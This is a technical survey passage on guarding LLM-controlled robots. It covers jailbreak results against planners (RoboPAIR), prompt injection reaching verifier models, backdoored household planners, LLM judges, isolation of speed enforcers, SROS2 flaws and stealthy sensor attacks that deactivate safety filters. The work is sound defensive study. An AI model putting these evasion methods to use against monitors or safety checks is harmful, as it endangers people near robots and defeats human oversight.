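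The designer gives RoboGuard general instructions, such as not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas. A *root-of-trust* model, separate from the planner and without access to the user's request, combines these instructions with the robot's current map and writes constraints in temporal logic. The algorithm then runs the planner's proposed actions through an automaton, as in the cold-store example, and passes the plan only if it meets every constraint. If the plan fails, the published algorithm discards it and returns only the safety constraints, although the paper describes the method as following the user's wishes as far as possible.

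Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies its constraints, whatever the planner proposes, even if the planner has been hijacked. The guarantee covers only the constraints that the model wrote. They trace RoboGuard's failures to missing or wrong constraints, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

Even the model's instructions contain a questionable rule. To stop the robot from blocking a place a, they suggest:

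G(goto(a) → F(!goto(a)))

This requires only that the plan include some later action other than going to location a. A plan to drive to the emergency exit and then answer the user meets this requirement but leaves the robot parked at the exit.

The simulated tests covered seven kinds of harmful task, including blocking an exit and driving into a person, with 210 trials per attack. The strongest attacks used RoboPAIR, a program in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another model complies. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

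| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with RoboGuard's verdicts | – | 2.5% |
| The same, plus the robot's map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, plus the constraints | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR with all of this information | – | 5.2% |

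All the harmless tasks still succeeded. On a physical Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. Zero successes in 35 attempts are consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%. In one run, the task was to find a person and hit them. The robot's map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let it explore, then blocked the approach once the person appeared.

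The constraints depend heavily on how the model generates its output. Removing step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate of attacks in the office building from 4.3% to 12.8%, and making the output more random as well raised it to 25.7%.

Later tests were much less favourable. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, an October 2026 comparison, ran five attacks on a GPT-4o planner. RoboGuard's check missed 82% of attempts, though only 24% ended in a hazard, because its replanning often steered the robot away from harm. RoboSafe, the best guardrail tested, missed 7%, and 6% ended in a hazard. However, the robot's software took about 4.5 times as long with RoboSafe as with no guardrail, compared with 2.8 times for RoboGuard.

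*RoboJailBench* (2026) suggests that RoboGuard's effectiveness depends on the type of attack. On requests that broke rules about permission, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 90% to 35%, but another kind of attack succeeded 95% of the time with or without RoboGuard. The benchmarks used different tasks, so these results aren't directly comparable with the original 2.3%, but they make that figure a poor estimate of how RoboGuard would perform against an attack its designers hadn't tried.

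### PROTEA

*PROTEA*, the defence developed alongside the work on backdoored household planners, has a language model judge the plan. It first removes objects the plan doesn't use from the description of the room. The model then labels each action malicious or not, and updates a record of the room before the next action. This record is meant to catch harm spread over several steps, such as pouring detergent into a glass and later emptying the glass into a coffee maker.

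For the tests, the team inserted 91 hand-written harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans, sometimes with five or more harmless steps between the harmful ones. In the table, *precision* is the share of flagged plans that were malicious, and *recall* is the share of malicious plans that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Whole plan at once: precision | Whole plan at once: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
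|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these models, PROTEA's step-by-step method was worse than showing the judge the whole plan at once. It caught hardly any more attacks and raised many more false alarms, for example when the robot approached a bin before throwing anything away. The method helped three other models, two of which, Phi-4 and Mixtral, caught only about half of the malicious plans when they judged each plan whole.

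All of these models are old by current standards, so a newer judge might well do better. But even in the best result, the judge missed 4.5% of the malicious plans, and none of the plans contained text designed to deceive it. The team also showed that a physical robot would carry out a harmful plan, throwing a medicine container in the bin, but didn't test whether PROTEA would have stopped it.

### When the check is itself a model

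Unlike a fixed rule, a model used as a safety check can be manipulated through its input, so its reliability depends on how much of that input an attacker can influence. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) attacks a multi-robot system in which the planner, the action-selection model and the verification model all receive the same prompt, so an injected instruction also reaches the verifier.

Several designs combine a model with fixed rules. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), a model lists the hazards of a command, how severe they are and whether the robot can prevent them. Fixed rules then reject a command, such as throwing a knife at a person, if it has a severe hazard that the robot can't prevent. They defer to a human if critical information is missing. Otherwise they authorise the command, with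 conditions that the robot must meet during the task.

Obi and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of unsafe commands accepted in a test set of 230. But the last rule authorises commands by default. If an attacker words a command so that the model doesn't list a hazard, the command is approved, and the conditions for the task won't cover that hazard either.

| System | What a model does | What fixed rules do | What an attacker may influence in the model's input |
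|---|---|---|---|
| ROSMonitoring | Nothing | Everything | – |
| RoboGuard | Writes constraints | Test the plan | Names and positions on the map |
| Obi and colleagues' gate | Lists hazards | Authorise, defer or reject | The command itself |
| PROTEA | Judges each action | Halt when the judge objects | The plan |

RoboGuard exposes its model to the least hostile text of the three, but Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would defeat it. Interpreting the rules in advance can reduce this exposure further. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules into fixed monitors that people can review before the robot starts work. One monitor blocks a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with bleach.

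A judge that uses a different model from the planner may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that models from different companies can share training data and design choices, so the same input may mislead both the planner and its judge.

### Whether a robot needs two gates

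Kim and colleagues argue that robots run by large AI models need a *decision gate*, which screens plans, and an *action gate*, which constrains motor commands. Their paper reports no experiments, but concrete cases can test the claim.

| Case | Decision gate | Action gate |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is inside a closed room | Rejects it | Passes it, unless it has the room's boundary |
| The source orders the gripper open during a drive | Rejects it | Passes it if it checks only driving speeds |
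| The goal is allowed, but the controller requests 3 m/s | Passes it | Reduces the speed |
| Someone steps into the path after approval | Has already approved the plan | Slows or stops the robot |
| The source sends velocity commands without a goal | Never receives them | Limits the speed and stops for obstacles |

The argument is strong for the last four cases, because each gate catches something that the other doesn't receive or can't check in time. It is weaker for keep-out areas, because an action gate with a trusted map and position estimate can enforce those alone, even against direct velocity commands. A goal check there mainly prevents a wasted trip. Both gates can also allow a safe delivery to the wrong room. Chepuri and Srivastava address this problem with signed missions.

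A second safety check adds little if it tests the same thing as the first. In Kim and Kim's simulations, which applied nearly the same braking rule to plans and commands, the drone entered the keepout zone about as often with both checks as with either one alone.

Gates that don't share information can also make a situation worse. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and freeze the robot with the pan in its grip. They propose that the decision gate instead raise the action gate's keep-out distance around the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and reject the plan only if the robot can't maintain that distance.

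A decision gate that cancels a task midway needs a controller that can end the movement safely with the current load. In an experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite, an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5 degrees.

The decision gate is also slower than the action gate. A robot that is already moving keeps going while the decision gate consults a model, so Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate apply stricter limits until the answer arrives. The robot can wait for the answer before starting toward a new goal, but it needs these temporary limits when its plan changes during a drive.

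## Protecting the enforcer from the attacker

A speed clamp or a goal check guarantees nothing if an attacker can edit it, switch it off or send commands that bypass it. How hard these attacks are depends mostly on where the enforcer runs. The table lists five places it can run, from weakest to strongest isolation, and shows which kinds of access defeat it in each.

| Where the enforcer runs | Attacker runs code inside the planner | Attacker has network access | Attacker has host access to the planner's computer |
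|---|---|---|---|
| In the planner's own process | Yes | Yes, if the base driver accepts commands from anyone | Yes |
| In a separate ROS 2 program | Often, through shared files and ports | Yes, if the base driver accepts commands from anyone | Yes |
| In a separate virtual machine | No | Only if that machine or the motors are on the network | Only with a flaw in the software that separates the machines |
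| On a separate processor | No | Only if the processor or the motors are on the network | Only if the computer can reprogram the processor |
| In a safety-rated controller or motor drive | No | Only if it accepts new settings over the network | Only if the computer can change its settings |

An attacker who controls only the command source can choose commands but can't run code, and can't defeat any of the five unless there is a bypass. Isolation hardly helps against an attacker with sensor access, because false readings mislead an enforcer that relies on them, wherever it runs.

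### Sharing a computer with the planner

Nav2 can load its planner, path controller, velocity smoother and Collision Monitor into a single process, which saves the time of copying messages between processes. Components in one process share memory, so if a flaw in the planner lets an attacker run code, that code can overwrite the speed limit without sending a message that anyone could block or log.

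An enforcer running in a separate process has its own memory, but the operating system may still let the planner interfere with it. If both programs run under the same user account, the planner can usually stop the enforcer, edit its settings file or open the port that leads to the motors. Giving the enforcer its own account prevents this and adds almost no overhead. A separate account doesn't protect against an attacker with administrator rights, which Laflamme obtained on the Unitree G1.

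The route from the enforcer to the motors also needs protection. Many robots use a CAN bus, a shared cable developed for cars, on which messages carry no proof of who sent them. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) recounts how University of Washington researchers got into a car's internal network and could disable its brakes whatever the driver did. An enforcer on a robot's main computer can't stop a second device on the same cable from commanding the wheels.

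A builder can look for bypasses by switching the enforcer off and trying every way of moving the robot, including the phone app, the hand controller and the manufacturer's service tools. Any method that still turns the wheels bypasses the enforcer. Some bypasses may be deliberate, such as a hand controller for moving a stuck robot, and these need their own speed limit.

### Access control in ROS 2

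By default, ROS 2 sends messages unencrypted, and any program on the network can publish velocity commands. SROS2 is a set of tools for changing that. It switches on security features in DDS, the messaging layer beneath ROS 2. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes three of them: authentication, access control and encryption. They work together like this:

1. The robot's owner creates a certificate for each program, which proves its identity.
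2. The owner writes and signs a permissions file that lists the topics each program may publish or subscribe to.
3. When two programs make contact, each checks the other's certificate and permissions.
4. They agree on keys and encrypt the messages between them.

For an enforcer, the important permissions might look like this.

| Program | May publish | May subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| Path controller | /cmd_vel_raw | Map and sensor topics |
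| Enforcer | /cmd_vel | /cmd_vel_raw and sensor topics |
| Base driver | Odometry | /cmd_vel |

If a hijacked path controller publishes on /cmd_vel, the base driver doesn't accept the message. Permissions can also cover services and parameters, so the owner can stop the navigation software from switching off the Collision Monitor or changing its zones.

The permissions apply to names, not message content. A path controller that may publish on /cmd_vel_raw can request any speed there, so the enforcer still has to check the values. Encryption doesn't help with false measurements either. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that it protects a message in transit but doesn't establish that the data match the robot's physical state.

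SROS2 also has weaknesses. *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) built a formal model of how ROS 2 programs communicate, searched it automatically for violations of the intended security rules, and found four flaws. The study assumes that the owner has configured everything correctly and that the attacker controls one robot in a group but can't forge certificates or break the encryption. That robot could still send commands to topics it had no permission for, read confidential messages and extract the security settings. In simulated and physical tests with software from Open Robotics and Amazon, a single malicious robot could shut down the whole system or cause other robots to crash.

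One flaw let a program keep its access after the owner had withdrawn it. According to the project page, *Secure SROS2*, the ROS 2 developers added certificate revocation to their development version in July 2022. Deng and colleagues regarded such fixes as temporary and proposed a different encryption scheme for access control.

Withdrawing access still seems awkward. Xia, Gao and Shi report in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (2025) that an owner can either wait for the credentials to expire or replace the security files on every device and restart the programs. They also found that SROS2 ties credentials only loosely to programs, so a malicious program that obtains another program's credentials can start a new program with those permissions. Anyone who can read the enforcer's key files could therefore publish on /cmd_vel as the enforcer. This is another reason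 to give the enforcer its own user account, with key files that the planner can't read.

Xia and colleagues also note that a subscriber can't identify which of several permitted programs sent a message. If the owner lets both the enforcer and a remote-control program publish on /cmd_vel, the base driver can't give priority to the enforcer's commands. The older ROS 1 has no comparable protection, so if some parts of a robot still use it, an attacker can enter there and reach protected ROS 2 topics through the bridge between the two systems. These attacks need a malicious program on the robot or in its group, which is plausible because 45 of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects that the team examined used packages from outside developers.

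An attacker with access to the host can defeat SROS2. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar, 2019) explains that DDS security assumes a secure operating system and doesn't keep checking that its own files and libraries are intact. The paper demonstrates two attacks, one that spies on the encryption library and one that alters a security settings file.

The tools are also easy to misconfigure. *SROS2* (2022), by the tools' developers, acknowledges that distributing the access-control files is prone to human error. Security also adds work to every message. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) warns that this matters for legged robots, whose control topics run at 100 to 1,000 messages a second, but it should matter much less for velocity commands at 20 a second. On balance, SROS2 is worth switching on because it shuts out anyone who has merely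 joined the robot's network, and that bypass is the easiest to exploit.

*Towards a Robotic Intrusion Prevention System* (Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues, 2024) adds a monitor that looks for signs of attack in ROS 2 traffic. When the monitor detects an attack, the robot switches to a mode with reduced functions, such as a lower speed. This is a sensible addition where a false alarm only slows the robot. But the monitor has little to detect if a hijacked planner sends ordinary-looking commands on its usual topic, so the speed limit has to apply even when there is no alarm.

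### Starving the enforcer

An attacker may be able to defeat the enforcer without altering it. The enforcer can guarantee the limits only if it runs on time, and a malicious program can make it run late by using up the processor, memory or network.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, tested this on a four-rotor drone with a Raspberry Pi computer. They ran the untrusted flight controller in a *container*, which gives a program its own restricted view of the system while sharing the operating system's kernel with everything else. A simple trusted controller ran outside it. The team limited the container to one of the four processor cores, restricted its memory and network use, and gave it no direct access to sensors or motors.

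They then attacked from inside the container in three ways, while the drone was flying:

- A program made constant demands on memory. Without a limit on memory traffic, the drone drifted and crashed. With the limit, it wobbled and recovered.
- A program flooded the channel that carries motor commands. The drone began to circle more and more widely until a monitor detected the error in its attitude, closed the channel and switched to the trusted controller.
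- The attacker shut down the untrusted controller. The monitor detected the silence and switched.

The first result shows that reserving a core for the enforcer isn't enough to isolate it. The container already had its own core, but the drone still crashed because all four cores share the same memory.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't escape from the container. That is a large assumption because containers share the host operating system's kernel, and the prototype ran ordinary Linux instead of the verified system the design called for. They preferred containers partly because a virtual machine used far more processor time. But their virtual machine emulated a different processor in software, which is slow, so the comparison is weak evidence about the kind of virtual machine used in the next test.

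### Two virtual machines on a rover

A *hypervisor* divides one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a test of this arrangement on a physical AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robotic rover that can travel at about 3 metres per second. The team added a lidar, a camera and a small computer board, and divided the board between two virtual machines.

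| | Safe machine | Rich machine |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Minimal Linux, lidar processing, safety monitor | Standard Linux, neural network that steers the rover |
| Hardware it controls | Lidar, motors | Camera, network connection |
| Internet access | No | Yes |

The hypervisor gave each machine its own processor cores, memory, Ethernet port and USB port. The machines exchanged data through two shared memory areas, one for each direction, and only one machine could write to each area. The neural network could therefore propose a speed and a turning rate but had no connection to the motors. An attacker with administrator rights on the rich machine would still have only source access.

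Every 100 milliseconds, the safe machine reduced the lidar data to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. It ignored points higher than the rover, which is half a metre tall. The distances determined which of three zones applied:

- In the outermost zone, it capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second.
- In the middle zone, it capped the speed at 1 metre per second.
- In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again.

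Outside all three zones, the network's commands passed unchanged. The team chose the limits by experiment because the rover's wheels slid on the corridor floor.

To test the front zones, the researchers commanded the rover to drive at a wall at nearly its top speed, and it stopped without touching the wall. In another test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the safe machine issued a stop command within one 100-millisecond cycle. A rover travelling at 1 metre per second covers 10 centimetres in that time.

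The simulated attack took place on a course about 20 metres long, with one right turn and one left. The neural network normally requests at most 1 metre per second. The team doubled its output using a multiplier they had built in, which could be set over the network connection, so the rover could receive commands for up to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved along the straight section, probably because the neural network had never learned to drive at that speed. As the walls came closer, in the turns and at some points on the straight, the safe machine reduced the speed to 1.5 metres per second and briefly to 1. The rover reached the end without a safety stop.

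This shows that the caps worked on a real robot with real sensors when the commands came from a machine that the attacker could influence. It is weak evidence that they would work against a determined attacker, though. The paper reports one such attack and acknowledges that it "might not be a proper cyber-attack". The network was still producing commands to follow the corridor, only at a higher speed. Nobody tried to steer the rover into a wall, break out of the rich machine or overload the hardware that the two machines share.

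The side zones are a more specific weakness. To avoid false stops in a corridor only about 2 metres wide, the team made these zones smaller than the rover's top speed would require. They justified this by noting that the network's output never exceeds 1 metre per second. But that limit is inside the untrusted machine, and the simulated attack removed it. A hostile source could command 3 metres per second at an angle to the wall, and the experiments don't show whether the rover would stop in time. A fixed cap of 1 metre per second in the safe machine would have restored the assumption without affecting ordinary driving.

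Isolation made the rover harder to build. The team had to divide the ports between the machines, reserve two processor cores for the safe one and spend several rounds getting ROS 2 to work with the shared memory. More than 99% of communication round trips took 10 microseconds or less. Timing was tighter in the team's other test, a motor-driven pendulum that needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. The slowest full cycle in that test, including the neural network, took 3.98 milliseconds.

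The trusted part is also still large, as it includes the hypervisor, a Linux system, ROS 2 and the manufacturers' lidar and motor software. A flaw in the safe machine's code for reading the shared memory could let an attacker in, so this code should accept only a few numbers in a fixed format.

### A separate processor

A second processor removes the need to trust a hypervisor. In S3A, an early design from 2012, Mohan and colleagues ran the untrusted controller on an ordinary computer and the trusted parts on a separate programmable chip. The chip contained a simple backup controller and the decision module of a Simplex design, and only the chip was connected to the sensors and the motor. Even an attacker with administrator rights on the computer could only send the chip a proposed command.

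The chip also checked for intrusions by timing the computer's work. Control programs for industrial machines tend to do the same calculation in every cycle, so each cycle takes almost the same time. The controller sent the chip a short message at the start and end of each calculation. In tests, the calculation took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds. The chip accepted times from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds, to allow for delays on the connection, and switched to the backup controller if a message came too early or too late. It also timed the computer's idle periods, so malicious code couldn't avoid the check just by running between calculations.

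The team tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised cart has to keep upright. They simulated an intrusion by adding harmless arithmetic to the controller, and the chip detected the extra running time within 5.7 microseconds. For comparison, they commanded the motor to topple the rod as fast as possible, with the chip monitoring only the rod and cart. Detection then took 100 milliseconds according to the paper's text, but 10 milliseconds according to its summary of the timings.

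Mohan and colleagues say that the chip would detect any change of 0.6 microseconds. But their figures suggest slightly less precision, because a calculation that normally takes 4.8 microseconds could take 0.9 microseconds longer and still finish within the permitted time. An attacker who changes only the controller's data, such as a target position, might not alter the timing at all.

The timing method is also a poor fit for most mobile robots today. To get steady times, the team switched off interrupts during the calculation and left a neighbouring processor core unused. A route planner takes longer in a cluttered room than in an empty one, and a language model's response time varies by whole seconds. S3A's placement of the chip between the computer and the motor is still useful for these robots. In that position, a chip that enforces the right rules protects the machine even if the timing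 check misses the intrusion.

Mohan and colleagues illustrate that condition with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged industrial motors by running them too fast and then too slowly. A decision module that didn't monitor motor speed would have let those commands through.

On a small robot, the separate processor can be a cheap microcontroller that reads a proposed speed over a wire, clamps it and passes it to the motor drives. This protects against a compromised main computer only if that computer can't install new software on the microcontroller. Many microcontrollers accept updates over the same cable that carries their data, which lets an attacker with access to the main computer replace the enforcer.

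### Speed limits in safety-rated hardware

Industrial robots often have a further layer that developers of navigation software rarely touch. The standard IEC 61800-5-2 defines safety functions for motor drives, the electronics that power the motors. Three are especially relevant here:

- *Safely-limited speed* keeps the motor from exceeding a set speed. If it does exceed the limit, the drive typically starts a stop.
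- *Safe torque off* removes the power that turns the motor. The robot then coasts unless it also has a brake.
- *Safe stop 1* slows the motor first and then removes the power.

The drive measures the motor's actual speed, so the limit doesn't depend on which program sent the command. The limit applies to each wheel separately. On a cart with wheels half a metre apart, a wheel limit of 1 metre per second means that |v| + 0.25|ω| can't exceed 1, where v is the forward speed in metres per second and ω is the turning rate in radians per second. If the cart is turning at 1.5 radians per second, it can move forwards at no more than 0.625 metres per second. This prevents the outer wheel from going too fast when the cart moves forwards and turns at the same time, which separate limits on v and ω can allow.

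The drive's limit usually stops the movement, whereas a clamp lets it continue. The ordinary software limit should therefore be slightly lower than the drive's, so that it catches honest mistakes before they cause a stop.

Safety laser scanners add distance. A scanner monitors a *protective field* in front of the robot and signals a stop if anything enters it. A safety controller, a small computer built for this purpose, reads the wheel speed and selects a larger field when the robot is moving faster. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the minimum depths, before any allowance for measurement error, would be:

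| Measured speed | Depth of the protective field |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 m/s | 0.23 m |
| Up to 1 m/s | 0.70 m |
| Up to 1.5 m/s | 1.43 m |
| Above 1.5 m/s | Stop immediately |

The planner cannot influence the choice of field. If the planner makes the robot speed up, the field grows, and if the robot exceeds the highest permitted speed, it stops.

ISO 3691-4 is the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include many warehouse robots. It specifies the safety functions such a truck needs and how reliable each must be, using the *performance levels* defined in ISO 13849. The levels run from a to e, and each covers a range of average dangerous failure rates. Equipment that detects people must reach level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

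### What a failure rate leaves out

If 1,000 trucks each work 4,000 hours a year, a level d function should fail dangerously at most four times a year across the fleet. The calculation assumes that parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Designers make dangerous failures rarer by using two channels that check each other, since both are unlikely to fail at once.

An attacker's actions don't follow a failure rate. Someone who can load a new program onto a safety controller can change both channels at once, and they will then agree with each other. The attacker can also make the same change to every truck in the fleet on the same day. The hardware keeps its performance level because no part has failed.

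In 2020 the security company Alias Robotics disclosed that the safety controller on several robots from Mobile Industrial Robots, a Danish maker of warehouse robots, still had the default password, which was easy to find in manuals. An attacker could use it to install an altered program on the controller that kept the robot from making an emergency stop when something came too close. The robot would still navigate normally, so staff might not notice the change until it failed to stop for someone.

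That controller was separate from the navigation computer and built for safety, so it belongs in the last row of the table at the start of this section. But anyone who could reach the controller over the network could defeat that separation with a default password.

The industrial security standard IEC 62443 defines four security levels by the attacker a system should withstand, from someone who causes a breach by accident to a skilled group with extensive resources. A buyer who wants a speed limit that holds during an attack needs both a security level and a performance level, because the security level covers protection of the settings and the performance level covers the reliability of the brakes.

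### Settings and updates

An enforcer needs occasional changes, and an attacker can use any method of making them to weaken it. Raising a speed cap from 1 to 10 metres per second leaves the code unchanged, so a check on the code alone won't detect it.

A useful precaution is to have two speed limits. The enforcer's code or hardware contains a fixed maximum, for example 1.5 metres per second, and operators can set any lower limit while the robot is running. A hijacked fleet server could then raise a temporary limit of 0.3 metres per second back to 1.5, but no higher. Changing the maximum should require an action that can't be performed by sending a message, such as turning a key switch on the robot.

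The enforcer must check each update's digital signature before installing it, using a key stored where the main computer can't replace it. It should also refuse older versions, because they may have valid signatures but known flaws. The signing key then belongs to the trusted part of the system, since anyone who steals it can replace the enforcer on every robot.

Mohan and colleagues avoided most of this in 2012 by assuming that trusted engineers would update the system rarely and in person. Many robots now receive updates over the internet, but a builder can still follow the older practice for the enforcer by giving it a separate update process and keeping its code small enough to need few changes.

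### What European law requires

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers most industrial robots sold in the EU. It excludes machinery built specially for military or police purposes and research machinery for temporary use in laboratories. Its definition of a safety component includes software, so an enforcer sold separately to protect people can count as one.

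Annex III of the regulation contains the technical requirements, and two of its points bear directly on enforcers. Point 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, has four main demands:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
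- The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether or not they were legitimate.

Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where the risks warrant it, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. It also forbids changes to a safety function's settings that could lead to a hazardous situation. Under part (f), a log of interventions and of new safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.

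These rules address the weakness that performance levels don't cover, and a published default password probably wouldn't count as adequate protection. But the regulation doesn't prescribe a separate processor or any other design, and "adequately" is open to wide interpretation. Detailed standards are supposed to provide the specifics. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) complained that these standards weren't expected until late that year.

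The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some older documents give 14 January, which the EU later corrected. The machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions includes the correction in its list of changes. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a guide to the amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, still gives 20 January.

The requirements on corruption are less certain to apply from that day. The industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone point 1.1.9 and part (f) of point 1.2.1. According to IBF Solutions, they wanted both to start on 11 December 2027, together with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay. Manufacturers should prepare for January and check the current text of the regulation for a postponement.

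The July amendments also mean that machinery is no longer directly subject to the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation.

Those safeguards may cover the enforcer and leave out the command source. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the amendments, says that an AI system has a safety function under the AI Act if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. Systems meant only for automation or convenience don't qualify. By that test, an AI model that brakes for people would have a safety function, but a language model that only chooses where the robot goes would not, even though an attacker who hijacked it could send the robot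 towards people.

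## What an enforcer cannot detect

Isolation and access control keep an enforcer's rules in force, but those rules cover only what the enforcer measures and what their author anticipated. A robot can still hit a wall because of a false laser reading, or carry the wrong parcel to the wrong room without breaking a limit. Someone can also keep the robot from moving by repeatedly triggering its safety stop.

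### How a false distance uses up the margin

Suppose a robot follows the stopping rule from earlier, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared. Every lidar reading is 30 centimetres too long, and a hostile source keeps requesting full speed towards a wall. When the robot reaches the wall, the lidar still measures 30 centimetres, and the rule permits 0.6 metres per second at that distance. The robot hits the wall at that speed, although the enforcer has applied its rule correctly.

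The table gives the speed at contact for this and other constant errors, assuming that the robot follows each limit without delay.

| Distance overstated by | Stopping rule | Stopping rule, after subtracting 10 cm from each reading | Nav2's approach zone, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.17 m/s | 0 | 0.03 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.29 m/s | 0 | 0.05 m/s |
| 30 cm | 0.60 m/s | 0.46 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
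| 1 m | 1.23 m/s | 1.16 m/s | 0.50 m/s |

Subtracting an allowance cancels errors up to its size but helps little with much larger ones. Nav2's approach zone does better because its limit is far stricter near an obstacle.

A false speed reading can do the same damage. If a robot travels at 1.2 metres per second but the enforcer reads 0.6, the enforcer calculates a stopping distance of 30 centimetres when the robot needs 96.

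The proofs described earlier give the allowance a designer needs for a given bound on measurement error, but they do not supply the bound. A data sheet might give a lidar's accuracy as 3 centimetres, but that figure applies only when nobody is interfering with the sensor. In *MirrorDrift* (2026), an attacker's moving mirror shifted a position estimate by up to 6.03 metres. The lidar was a recent automotive model with built-in protection against interfering signals, but the mirror sends no signal of its own. An error of that size would let a robot drive through a keep-out area, and no designer could allow for it indoors, because a robot with a 6-metre allowance would never enter a corridor.

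*GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a filter that varies the allowance instead. It calculates how large an error an attacker could cause in the robot's perception in each state, and increases the allowance where that error could be larger. For example, an attacker can more easily shift a landmark-based position estimate in a direction where few landmarks confirm it.

Enforcers also differ in how well they tolerate bad data. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) added random noise to the distances that several filters received in a humanoid simulator. One filter had far more collisions even at low noise levels, while a barrier filter stayed fairly stable. But random noise is a mild test because, unlike a constant error, it partly averages out.

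Enforcers that rely on learned predictions can also miss an unsafe action, because a confident but wrong prediction makes it appear certified. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the *predictive safety illusion* in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*. Checks on goals don't help either, since the goal may be legitimate. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From bits to atoms* that attacks on perception or localisation can lead to unsafe actions that such higher-level checks don't detect.

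### Errors that stay below the alarm threshold

A common defence is to compare each sensor reading with a prediction. A program called an *estimator* predicts the robot's next state from its commands, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new reading. An alarm sounds if the reading is too far from the prediction. This detects a sudden jump of a metre, but a threshold on single readings doesn't limit the total error that can build up over many readings.

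Suppose the estimator runs 20 times a second, moves halfway towards each reading and raises an alarm when a reading differs from its estimate by 2 centimetres. False readings that stay just under that threshold could shift the estimate by almost 1 centimetre per cycle, or about a metre in five seconds.

*Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) analyses an attack that uses false sensor readings to defeat a barrier filter. The attacker can replace the readings and knows the alarm threshold, the estimator's settings and its current estimate. The false readings push the estimate towards the middle of the safe set, so the computed value of the barrier function is too high. The filter then permits commands that are unsafe in the robot's true state. The attack also requires an unsafe command, which a hijacked source would send.

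*Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024), by the same two researchers, describes an attack that needs little of the knowledge their earlier one required. The attacker only observes the estimator's inputs and outputs and builds a model from them. In a pendulum example, this attack drove the system out of its safe set while the filter was running, so keeping the filter's design secret is poor protection.

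Arnström and Teixeira also proposed a detector for their own attack. Ordinary noise pushes the estimate towards danger about as often as away from it, but the attack always pushes it towards apparent safety. The detector averages the direction of the errors over time and raises an alarm if the average is too far to one side. An attacker who knew about the detector could probably still attack by pushing the estimate more gently, so the detector may only slow the attack down.

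In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) calculated how large an error an attacker can cause in a machine's estimate of its own state without triggering an alarm. They assumed that the attacker controls every sensor and that the machine has linear equations of motion. The error stays bounded only if the machine's own dynamics make old errors fade. Errors in a wheeled robot's position don't fade, because a robot that is 10 centimetres to the left of its estimated position stays there, so the hidden error can keep growing.

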